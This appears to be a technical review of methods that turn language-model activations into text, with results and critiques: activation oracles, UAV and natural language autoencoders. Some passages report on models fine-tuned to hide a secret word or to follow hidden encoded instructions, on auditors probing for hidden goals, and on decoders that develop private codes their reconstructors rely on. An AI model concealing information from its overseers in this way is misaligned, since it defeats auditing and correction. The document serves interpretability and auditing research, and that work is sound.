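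*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this idea so that a model can describe an activation in sentences. The researcher runs the target model on a source text and copies one activation. The researcher then runs the same model, or another one, on a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the activation at "X" in a chosen layer with the copied one, and lets the model continue writing. The researcher can also elicit a description with a prompt that contains a few examples of subjects and their descriptions.

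In one of their examples, they copied the activation at the final token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open language model. Given activations from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits the word "Wales" alone. With layer 4 it described a title held by queens and queens consort, and with layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It did not name Diana until layer 6, when it also mentioned her dates, marriage and charity work. The sequence suggests that the model gradually combined the final word with those before it.

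The detail in the last description is harder to interpret. After patching, no more information can enter from the source text, but the model can still add its own in the many remaining layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that information "can be decoded from the patched representation" by the remaining computation, not that the activation stores all of it. If the activation only identified Diana, the model might still be able to supply her birth year.

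The same problem affects their comparison with linear probes, which tested whether facts about a subject could be recovered from its activation, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Patching did significantly better than probes on six of twelve tasks and worse on one. On chief executives it scored 47.8%, against 5.0% for the probe. However, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when asked normally, so the model could supply the answer itself even if the patched activation represented only the company. Patching was also scored more leniently. It counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of output after insertion at any layer, while the probe got one answer. Half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which left little data for training a probe. The result shows that patching is a convenient way to get information out of a model, but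 it is weak evidence about how much of that information was in the activation.

SelfIE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also inserts activations into a prompt and asks the model to interpret them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested a version of SelfIE that puts the activation in five placeholder positions and a version of Patchscopes that puts it in one. Neither method trains the model on example interpretations, so the output depends heavily on how the model happens to react to a vector in an unfamiliar place.

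### Training on questions about activations

*LatentQA* deals with this unfamiliarity by training a model to answer questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) placed instructions that would affect the target model's behavior, such as telling it to talk like a pirate, before ordinary prompts and collected its activations. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about each instruction, such as a question about the assistant's tone. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target model to give those answers when given the activations and the question.

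Some activations came from the instruction itself, but others came only from the user's message, or from that message and the assistant's reply. Without the instruction's own activations, the decoder had to rely on traces that the instruction had left on later parts of the conversation. The training answers still describe the instruction, though, not the target model's reaction to it. If the target model ignored an instruction to be formal, the correct training answer would still be "formal". *Understanding AI from the Inside* also questions how well the learned mapping from activations to text generalizes.

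Activation oracles extend LatentQA to a wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about one million examples from three kinds of task:

- questions about instructions, from the LatentQA dataset
- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, for example whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- prediction of up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle received

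The last task accounts for about 60% of the examples. The answers come from the text, so nobody has to write them and the researchers could make as many examples as they wanted. The tokens to be predicted never overlap with those that supplied the activations. Predicting earlier tokens encourages the oracle to recover context stored in the activations. Predicting later tokens gives weaker assurance that it does this, because an oracle could recover part of the text and use its general knowledge of language to continue it.

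An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question. Just after the oracle's first layer, the system adds a target activation v to the activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. If h has length 5 and v has length 3, the system multiplies v by 5/3 before adding it. This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers without special adjustment, but it discards any information in the length of v. Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h instead, because replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

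The main tests required information that was absent from the source text. One used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help users guess a secret word without writing it. When given activations from conversations that did not reveal the word, the oracle produced the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals. On a test involving hidden instructions in an encoded prompt, it scored 59% against 52%. Over four auditing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier method that used internals, and it had the best overall score on three.

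The oracle had never received activations from these specially trained models, so it had to generalize to read them. Oracles are also more convenient, since they need only one question, while some of the other methods need several steps tuned for each task. However, the researchers did use separate validation prompts to choose the better of two questions for each test.

Another test used models trained on facts about 100 invented people. When the source text was only a person's name, oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about attributes such as the person's favourite food, compared with about 5% for patching without training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The models themselves could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only part of what the models had learned.

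Varied training data seems to help. With the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the question answering with token prediction improved most scores for Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. Using all one million examples improved them further. But every training answer concerns the source text or an instruction, because answers are available for those, and none is a verified report of a plan or a belief. When an auditor asks about a model's hidden goal, the oracle relies on skills learned from easier questions, and it often gives a confident answer when it is wrong.

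### One decoder for several target models

LatentQA and activation oracles need a new decoder for each target model, which takes a lot of compute when the target is large. Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) uses one language model to decode activations from several others. Like the system for describing films, it uses an adapter, but its adapter turns each activation into 64 vectors instead of one. Every target model and layer needs its own adapter.

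Training begins with a form of inversion, in which the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns from about 469,000 short texts to produce vectors from which the decoder can recover the source text. The adapter and some weights added to the decoder then learn to answer about 950,000 questions about topics, sentiments and facts in such texts. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the texts. In a version that needs less training, the researchers train the decoder with one target model and then keep it fixed, so each new target model needs only a new adapter.

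The researchers tested UAV on 1,500 questions, scoring answers by how closely their meaning matched reference answers. Unrelated text would typically score near 0, and a perfect match scores 1. These are the average scores for activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

| Decoder | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV using Llama 3.1 8B itself | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
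| UAV using Qwen3 4B | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| LatentQA | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| SelfIE | −0.006 | −0.285 | −0.005 | −0.136 |
| Patchscopes | 0.016 | −0.322 | −0.009 | −0.147 |

Whether a decoder is trained matters far more here than which trained method is used. The decoder that matches the target model beats the general-purpose decoder most clearly on facts, a pattern that was fairly consistent across target models. The general-purpose decoder did about as well on gist. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* attributes its weaker results on facts to small errors in translating between two models' activation spaces, which would damage a date or a name more than a general topic.

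Decoder size may also explain some of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen3 4B, and the advantage on facts was greatest for the two target models that were larger than the shared decoder. Gemma 3 4B, which is similar in size to the shared decoder, showed no clear overall difference. Qwen3 14B scored 0.388 overall on Llama's activations, higher than Llama 3.1 8B scored on its own activations. A larger decoder from another model family can therefore make up for the mismatch, at least on these questions.

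Removing the activation shows how much performance depends on it. A decoder fine-tuned on the questions but given no activation still improved considerably on classification, presumably because it had learned what answers usually looked like. It remained much weaker on facts and gist, which require information about the particular text. Classification scores alone could therefore make a decoder seem better at reading activations than it is.

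Even with the activation, details were unreliable. Two language models judged 50 of the answers UAV gave to factual questions using activations from Qwen3 4B. They rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of cases, but the details in only 24% to 30%. One source text reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon. UAV kept the country and the subject but changed who did what, writing that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp.

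### Training signals and checks compared

Only vec2text checks its answer while producing it. Users can check the film decoder's answer in a similar way afterwards if they have the original encoder. The other methods provide no independent measure of whether a particular answer matches the activation, so users must rely on the decoder's average performance or look for outside evidence.

| Design | What the decoder receives | Training signal | Output | Built-in check |
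|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding adapter for films and users | A film or user embedding and a task | Texts that a larger model wrote from titles or lists of films | Summaries, reviews, profiles | Re-embedding the text, or predicting ratings from it, after writing |
| Vec2text | A text embedding, then each guess and its embedding | The source texts | A reconstruction of the source text | Re-embedding every guess with the original encoder |
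| Logit lens | One activation | None | Probabilities for single tokens | None |
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | An activation inserted into a prompt | None | A word, an answer or a description | None |
| LatentQA | Activations and a question | Model-written answers about instructions | An answer | None |
| Activation oracles | Activations, their layer and a question | Answers about instructions, dataset labels and nearby tokens | An answer | None |
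| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 64 vectors made from one activation, and a question | The source texts, then model-written answers about them | An answer | None |

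## Rebuilding the vector from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains its decoder by scoring how closely a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from the description alone. This score needs no labels. A high score means that the description carries information about the activation, but the description's claims may still be false. Researchers have trained an NLA that rebuilds activations almost as well as a standard one, although nearly everything it writes about the source text is false.

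### The decoder and the reconstructor

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. The code is usually a short list of numbers, but in an NLA it is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their version in May 2026. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and reported early results in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

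Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The decoder's prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The system multiplies the activation by a constant and inserts it at a placeholder token in this prompt. For open models, this scaling makes the activation much longer than the vector of an ordinary word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect, without having studied it carefully, that a signal this strong can pass through the decoder's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

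The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. To predict the activation, the system runs the description through these layers, multiplies the vector at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector.

Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the activations and the predictions:

L = average of |h − R(d)|²

Here h is an activation, d is the decoder's description of it, and R(d) is the reconstructor's prediction of h from d. The formula has no term for whether d is true or whether a person could read it.

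### Fraction of variance explained

A squared error is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how widely the activations are spread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a system that ignores its input and always predicts the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the average activation)

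Suppose an NLA has only two activations to describe, the toy vectors (2, 1, 2) for "The cat slept on the sofa" and (2, −2, −1) for "Interest rates rose in March". Their average is (2, −0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 4.5 from it. The decoder describes the first as "A kitten dozed on the couch", and the reconstructor predicts (1, 2, 2). It describes the second as "Interest rates fell in March", and the reconstructor predicts (2, −2, 0). The squared errors are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, so the FVE is 1 − 1.5/4.5, or about 0.67.

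Both descriptions contain false claims, yet the score is typical of a good NLA. The score would be much lower if the descriptions were of the wrong text altogether. If the decoder swapped the two descriptions, the errors would rise to 13 and 26 and the FVE would fall to about −3.3.

An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions account for 70% of the variation among activations, not that 70% of the claims are true or that 70% of the facts in the activation were preserved. A fact that matters a lot to an auditor may account for very little of the variation. If a hidden intention contributed 1% of it, a description could omit the intention and lower the FVE by only about 0.01.

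### The warm start

An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a decoder, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, a round of ordinary fine-tuning on example descriptions. They cut documents off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write about the text up to that point. The decoder learned to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from Claude's text.

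Claude was instructed to list the four or five features that would most help a language model predict the next words, with the last feature always describing the very end of the text. One document, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the phrase "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude wrote that the name needed completing, that the narrative was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that the text was in the style of a formal chronicle.

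Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what the target model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations, since a document has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might imagine. They did not study the problem carefully. The style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and topic headings, persists through the rest of the training.

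Chalnev used a different warm start, in which the decoder learned from about 50,000 examples like those used to train activation oracles.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

After the warm start, an NLA typically has an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The next stage needs no summaries from Claude. In each step:

1. The decoder writes descriptions of a batch of activations. For the open models, it writes several for each activation.
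2. The reconstructor predicts the activation from each description.
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring its predictions closer to the original activations.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the decoder to make descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

The decoder needs reinforcement learning because it chooses its description one word at a time. A small change in its weights changes the probabilities of those choices, but the error can't be backpropagated through the chosen words. Training updates the decoder and the model that rebuilds the vector in parallel, treating each as fixed when computing the other's update.

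A description that no person could understand would still score well if the reconstructor could rebuild the vector from it. To discourage such text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the decoder's current next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start.

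Suppose that after the words "The state is", the warm-start decoder gave "Texas" a probability of 0.8 and "Ohio" a probability of 0.2. If the decoder still gives those probabilities later in training, the divergence is 0. If it has reversed them, the divergence is

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83

and the decoder loses some multiple of that from its reward. It will therefore tend to depart from its original way of writing only where doing so improves the reconstruction enough to cover the cost.

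### How the scores change during training

FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated finished training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions became more informative. They built five tests from situations in which they could anticipate some of what an activation would encode, and checked whether the descriptions recovered it. Performance improved as FVE rose for all three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), though some gains were small. On the classification test, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end.

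A language model that only read the source text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are useful for comparing stages of training, but they cannot show that a description contains anything the text does not. Their results also give little reason to compare different NLAs by FVE. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout and the best results on four of the five tests, although differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret.

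Another experiment suggests that decoders gain much of their ability to read activations during the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took decoders from four points in the training of the Opus 4.6 NLA and fine-tuned each to answer questions about activations. All four did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. However, more reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the answers, and the decoder taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones.

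### From a good reconstruction to a true description

The inference from a high score to a true description has several steps:

1. The reconstructor learns nothing about the particular activation except what the description conveys.
2. A close reconstruction therefore means that the description carries information about that activation.
3. The reconstructor gets the information from the ordinary meaning of the words.
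4. A false claim would lead the reconstructor to a different vector and lower the score.
5. Training therefore removes false claims and leaves descriptions that are mostly true.

The first two steps are sound, at least when the score is well above the shuffled baseline. The third has reasonable support in Anthropic's NLAs. The reconstructor learned to rebuild activations from Claude's readable English before it saw any of the decoder's descriptions, and the penalty keeps the decoder close to the English it started with. The warm start does seem to keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without one, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as their FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen this in runs with a warm start, though they think it would probably appear with enough further training. They also found that paraphrasing a description usually lowers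 FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the information lay in some hidden feature of the wording.

The improvement on the five tests supports the last two steps, since it suggests that descriptions contain more true content when reconstruction improves. Work on models that conceal something also supports them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied "Taboo" models, each fine-tuned to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, even for Taboo models not used in the training.

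A secret word is a favourable case, however, because it presumably accounts for much of the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. A decoder can hardly describe that difference well enough to rebuild it without conveying the word in some way. Most claims in a description concern details that contribute much less to the reconstruction, and the fourth step is weak for those claims.

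### How a false claim can identify a vector

Šekrst and Geld object to that step. In their example, the first clause of a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry", and the second clause is about softening bad news. Suppose the reconstructor can find the vector from the first clause alone. Deleting the second clause would then not affect the score, and neither would replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

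They present this as a limiting case. In practice the second clause would probably move the reconstruction a little. A false claim improves the score if it moves the reconstruction towards the right vector, and a true claim worsens the score if it moves the reconstruction away. In the toy example, calling the cat a kitten worsens the score because it moves the reconstruction to (1, 2, 2). Calling it an interest rate would worsen the score far more. Both claims are false, and their effects on the score differ only because one moves the reconstruction farther than the other.

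True claims will often bring the prediction closest, which creates some pressure towards truth. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, so the pressure was too weak to reduce it.

Chalnev's results show how much identification can exceed accuracy. Chalnev had the decoder describe 1,000 activations from the target model, Qwen3 8B, with 128 tokens for each description, then rebuilt a vector from each description and looked for the nearest original. The nearest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev considers this mostly a check that the cycle of describing and rebuilding works, not evidence that the descriptions are good.

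The descriptions were often wrong. For a source text in which Alice gives some apples to Bob, the decoder described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Someone could easily use this description to pick out the right activation from 1,000 unrelated ones, since few of the others would concern a girl giving away countable objects, but they would be misled about the girl's name and what she gave away.

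The decoder also missed information that the activations contained. Chalnev gave the target model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and decoded the activation just before the answer. For 50 problems with two-digit answers, none of the descriptions contained the right answer, and the numbers in them were mostly ones like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the problem. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of the answer every time.

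This evidence suggests that training had rewarded the decoder more for guessing at the surrounding text than for reporting what the model had computed. Chalnev thinks the design encourages this. The reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, so text that resembles the source text tends to put it into a similar state. In the extreme case, the decoder would quote the source text exactly. Anthropic's NLAs do sometimes quote it, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens, which is too few to reproduce many of the training texts in full.

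### Swapping the meanings of words

In Šekrst and Geld's account, a reconstructor can read English normally and still accept false claims. Denamganaï proves a more general result that also undermines the third step, which assumes that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA might describe an activation from a text about Dallas as "The state is Texas" and one from a text about Cleveland as "The state is Ohio". A modified version could have a decoder that writes "Ohio" wherever the original writes "Texas", and the reverse, and a reconstructor that swaps the two words back before making its prediction.

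| Source text | Activation | Original description | Relabelled description | Prediction from either | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Dallas | (3, 0, 0) | "The state is Texas" | "The state is Ohio" | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| About Cleveland | (0, 3, 0) | "The state is Ohio" | "The state is Texas" | (0, 3, 1) | 1 |

The average activation is (1.5, 1.5, 0), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 4.5 from it. The FVE is therefore 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78, in the original version, where both descriptions are true, and also in the relabelled version, where both are false.

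The proof extends this to any reversible relabelling. Let D(h) be the description that the decoder writes of activation h, and let σ be a rule that turns every text into a different one without ever giving two texts the same replacement. The new decoder writes σ(D(h)). The new reconstructor first undoes the rule, which is written σ⁻¹, and then works as before. Its prediction is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(D(h)))) = R(D(h))

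This equals the original prediction for every activation. Any score that depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, such as FVE or cosine similarity, must therefore be the same for both NLAs.

Denamganaï's companion result concerns the person or model reading the descriptions. A reader who takes the relabelled text at face value draws the same conclusions as someone who exchanges the words in the original text and then reads it. Asked whether the Dallas text concerns Texas or Ohio, that reader will choose Ohio. If σ assigned every description a random replacement, the FVE would still be 0.78, but the reader would do no better than with the description of an unrelated activation. Therefore, no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

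These results come from comparing relabelled versions of the same NLA. As Denamganaï notes, they do not show whether, among the NLAs that training produces, those with better reconstructions are also more readable.

The penalty also makes some relabellings less likely than others. It depends on the wording of the description, and it is part of the training but not of the reconstruction score. A decoder that learned during the warm start to write "Texas" about Dallas would incur a larger penalty for switching to "Ohio", as in the calculation above. Anthropic's training therefore favours the original convention over the swapped one, provided the warm start taught the original. Chalnev's penalty gives less protection, because it compares the decoder with the original language model, which receives neither the activation nor the decoder's prompt. Both "The state is Texas" and "The state is Ohio"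 are normal English, so that penalty would discourage gibberish but do little to prevent a swap.

### Fixed encoders and trainable reconstructors

Inversion systems such as vec2text avoid this problem because they check each guess with the original encoder, which stays fixed while the inverter is trained. If the inverter started writing "Ohio" for "Texas", the encoder would return the embedding of a sentence about Ohio, and the distance to the target would grow. The relabelling proof only applies when the reconstructor can learn to undo the swap, and a fixed encoder cannot.

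An NLA has no fixed encoder like vec2text's, and its reconstructor keeps learning alongside the decoder. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* describes a small reproduction in which the decoder learned to exploit the weaknesses of a reconstructor frozen after the warm start. When the reconstructor was instead updated at every step, it adapted to whatever the decoder wrote, and the reward became uninformative. Retraining it every ten steps worked better. A vec2text encoder can stay fixed because it defines the embedding, whereas a frozen reconstructor only imperfectly estimates how descriptions correspond to activations.

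Researchers can still test for private codes with a second reconstructor that did not train with the decoder. If the first relies on a private code, the second should be unable to use it. Dingeto ran this test with small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes. Each text came from a template with slots to fill, so Dingeto knew exactly what every activation could contain.

In all five runs with standard training, the decoders developed private codes, using false wording that their own reconstructors depended on. In the market scenes, one code occupied a slot whose value had not yet appeared in the text, so the activation could not have contained it. The decoder was using that slot to pass on other information. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the affected slots made a difference to the reconstruction with the original reconstructors, but only 8% to 23% did with independent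 ones. True claims still made a difference with the independent reconstructors, so they were not just worse at the task. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave much the same result.

Dingeto eliminated the codes by adding simple linear predictors during the target model's training, to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. Descriptions from NLAs trained on the changed models gave those facts correctly almost every time, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. This remedy requires access to the target model's training and deciding in advance which facts matter. It only partly worked on Pythia 160M, a small pretrained model. Probes could read the chosen facts reliably, but the decoder's descriptions gave them correctly less than half the time.

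Full-sized NLAs show less sign of private codes. Denamganaï tested the ones that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B by running each one's reconstructor on the other's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own on the Qwen descriptions. On the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests some private convention. The extreme relabelling in the proof is therefore possible but does not seem to normally happen, and false claims can survive without it.

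### Changing what the warm start teaches

If reconstruction by itself favoured true descriptions, training would correct any mistakes in the warm start, so its content would matter little. Researchers tested this in 2026 by changing the warm-start text that Claude wrote. Denamganaï cites the result as a case where reconstruction was good but readers could not take the descriptions at face value.

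The experiments used Anthropic's released training code and Qwen2.5 7B, with 20,000 documents instead of the original 100,000. A control NLA with an ordinary warm start reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75 on the larger set. Everything else stayed the same across runs.

For their first change, they added a line from the Roman senator Cato the Elder, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to the end of every description by Claude. They chose it because no one would plausibly attribute this opinion to Qwen. After the warm start, the decoder reliably added the sentence to its own descriptions, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and the sentence used some of them without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, because it was the same for every activation.

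The next change was harder to remove because it ran through the whole description. Claude had to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote. For example, it compared the items of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the decoder's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection.

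The last change made the content false. The researchers told Claude to work out which features of the text mattered and then write related nonsense in which every statement was untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art form came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century and that the text had listed exactly four materials. Some of what Claude wrote was still true. For example, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

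To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and score each from 0 for false to 1 for true, with generous partial credit. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the source text. This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, in which an explanation is plausible if it convinces people. They avoid the word "true" because they cannot observe what the model was computing.

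| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor when given Claude's own text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the whole NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude's false descriptions were initially much less useful to the reconstructor than its ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of that disadvantage, though 99.3% of the claims were still implausible. It also made the descriptions slightly more accurate, but someone relying on them would hardly notice.

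The ordinary NLA is arguably the more worrying of the two. As its reconstructions improved during this stage of training, its descriptions became less accurate, and the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The fourth and fifth steps of the inference imply that this share should have risen.

One of the test texts described following a set on a squat machine with a manual exercise, and it broke off partway through the word "exercise". Both NLAs correctly identified the subject as exercise and the ending as "exer". The ordinary one also described the text as marketing for the rehabilitation of elderly people, and the one with the false start described it as being about a book. Both descriptions included made-up quotations. The researchers preferred the ordinary NLA's description, but neither would have given a reader an accurate idea of the text.

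The Carthage results and the false warm start are consistent. Reinforcement learning quickly removed wording unrelated to the activation, but it did not remove the false claims, which varied with the text and so could help the reconstructor.

### How false descriptions can be sufficient

One of the researchers' two explanations for the high FVE of the false descriptions is that a few true details account for most of it, especially the last word of the text, which even the false warm start usually quoted correctly.

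Evidence from another NLA supports this. *Some observations about NLA explanations* analyzes 40,000 descriptions of activations from Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all of the descriptions have three parts. The first gives the document's type and subject, the second quotes and explains some of the context, and the third describes the final token. The analysis reports that deleting the third part damages the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two together. The researchers who changed the warm start then trained an NLA on Qwen2.5 7B using only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 with less training than the control.

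Much of a description may therefore contribute little to the score. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that, in Qwen3 8B experiments, a small deduction from the reward for every token made the descriptions 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE. A larger deduction shortened them by about 40% and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. The content of text that hardly affects the reconstruction can change almost freely without affecting the score, and in a typical description such text includes many of the claims a reader would find most interesting.

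The other explanation is that the false claims carry information because they are related to the text. Claude had to write nonsense related to each passage, so its nonsense about a textile workshop differed from its nonsense about Beethoven. A reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which subjects. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on apparently unrelated numbers from another model picks up that model's preference for a certain animal. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not establish how much each contributes.

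A quick follow-up suggests that the text need not be a description. Here the warm start trained the decoder to quote the last 64 tokens of the source text. The decoder did this badly, and after the warm start the NLA had an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control. After reinforcement learning, both had an FVE of about 0.67, and the decoder was writing loose imitations of the source text. Given a passage from Aristophanes on how wise people learn from their enemies, it produced old-fashioned prose about friendship and prudence that repeated the passage's last few words several times.

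These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a modest amount of data, and the follow-up was too informal to be strong evidence. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often than any of the Qwen versions, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. The design may also have helped the false descriptions persist. Assuming the released code applies the usual penalty, that penalty would have kept the decoder close to the false warm start, just as it normally keeps it close to an honest one. The results therefore don't show which descriptions reconstruction alone would favour, but they do show that the training used in practice can reach nearly the same FVE from a false starting point as from an honest one and leave the descriptions false.

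## Knowledge the decoder supplies itself

A decoder can correctly answer a question about an activation without reading anything the target model knew. It may recover the source text from the activation and answer from that, use facts stored in its own weights, or take the answer from the wording of the question. Many common tests cannot distinguish these cases from ones where the decoder does read the target model's knowledge. On tests that can, some decoders fail completely, while others recover facts and secret words that appear nowhere in the prompt.

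Suppose the target model reads "the United States" and someone asks a decoder which currency the country uses. The decoder may find "dollar" in the activation, or it may recover only the name of the country and supply the currency itself. If the question is "Does this country use the dollar?", a decoder that tends to answer yes can be correct without recovering even the country. All three answers are correct, but only the first reveals what the target model had retrieved.

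### A baseline that sees only the text

Li and colleagues compared two decoders with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the source text and the question but no activations. They used six sets of facts from earlier tests of decoders, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company behind a product. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. These are the average scores.

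| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | The source text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The averages don't show some differences between tasks. With Llama, the LatentQA decoder did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), but significantly worse on the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58).

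The baseline shows that a model can pass the test with only the source text and common knowledge. The decoders still needed the activations, which were their only way of knowing which country or athlete the question was about. A high score is therefore evidence that the target model's activations still contain the source text, but not that the target model has added anything to it.

### Answering from recovered text

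The baseline had the exact source text, which a decoder doesn't have, so Li and colleagues checked whether a decoder could recover enough of the text from the activations to answer the same way. They trained inverters on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model that had never received an activation.

Given the activations of every token, this two-step system also averaged 0.64. It did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on three of the six tasks, significantly better on one, and significantly worse on the two about athletes. With a single activation, the reconstructions were poorer. The better of two inverters, combined with the ordinary model, beat Patchscopes significantly on two tasks and did worse on three. But Patchscopes had more chances to succeed, because an answer counted if it appeared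 after insertion at any layer.

Researchers now call this route text inversion. The experiment shows that decoders can use it, but not that they do. A reconstruction could in principle also contain some of the target model's own knowledge, but Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because they trained the inverters to reproduce the text exactly. To find out where a decoder's answers come from, they needed facts that the target model had learned and the decoder had not.

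### People who do not exist

PersonaQA is a collection of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then gave a target model text about one person, passed the model's activations to a decoder that had not been trained on the biographies, and asked the decoder about one of that person's attributes.

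In the first of three versions, the attributes fit the stereotypes that a name suggests, so anyone could guess some of them. The second reassigned the same attributes at random. The third, called Fantasy, used invented attributes as well as invented people. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes with Llama.

| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
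| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

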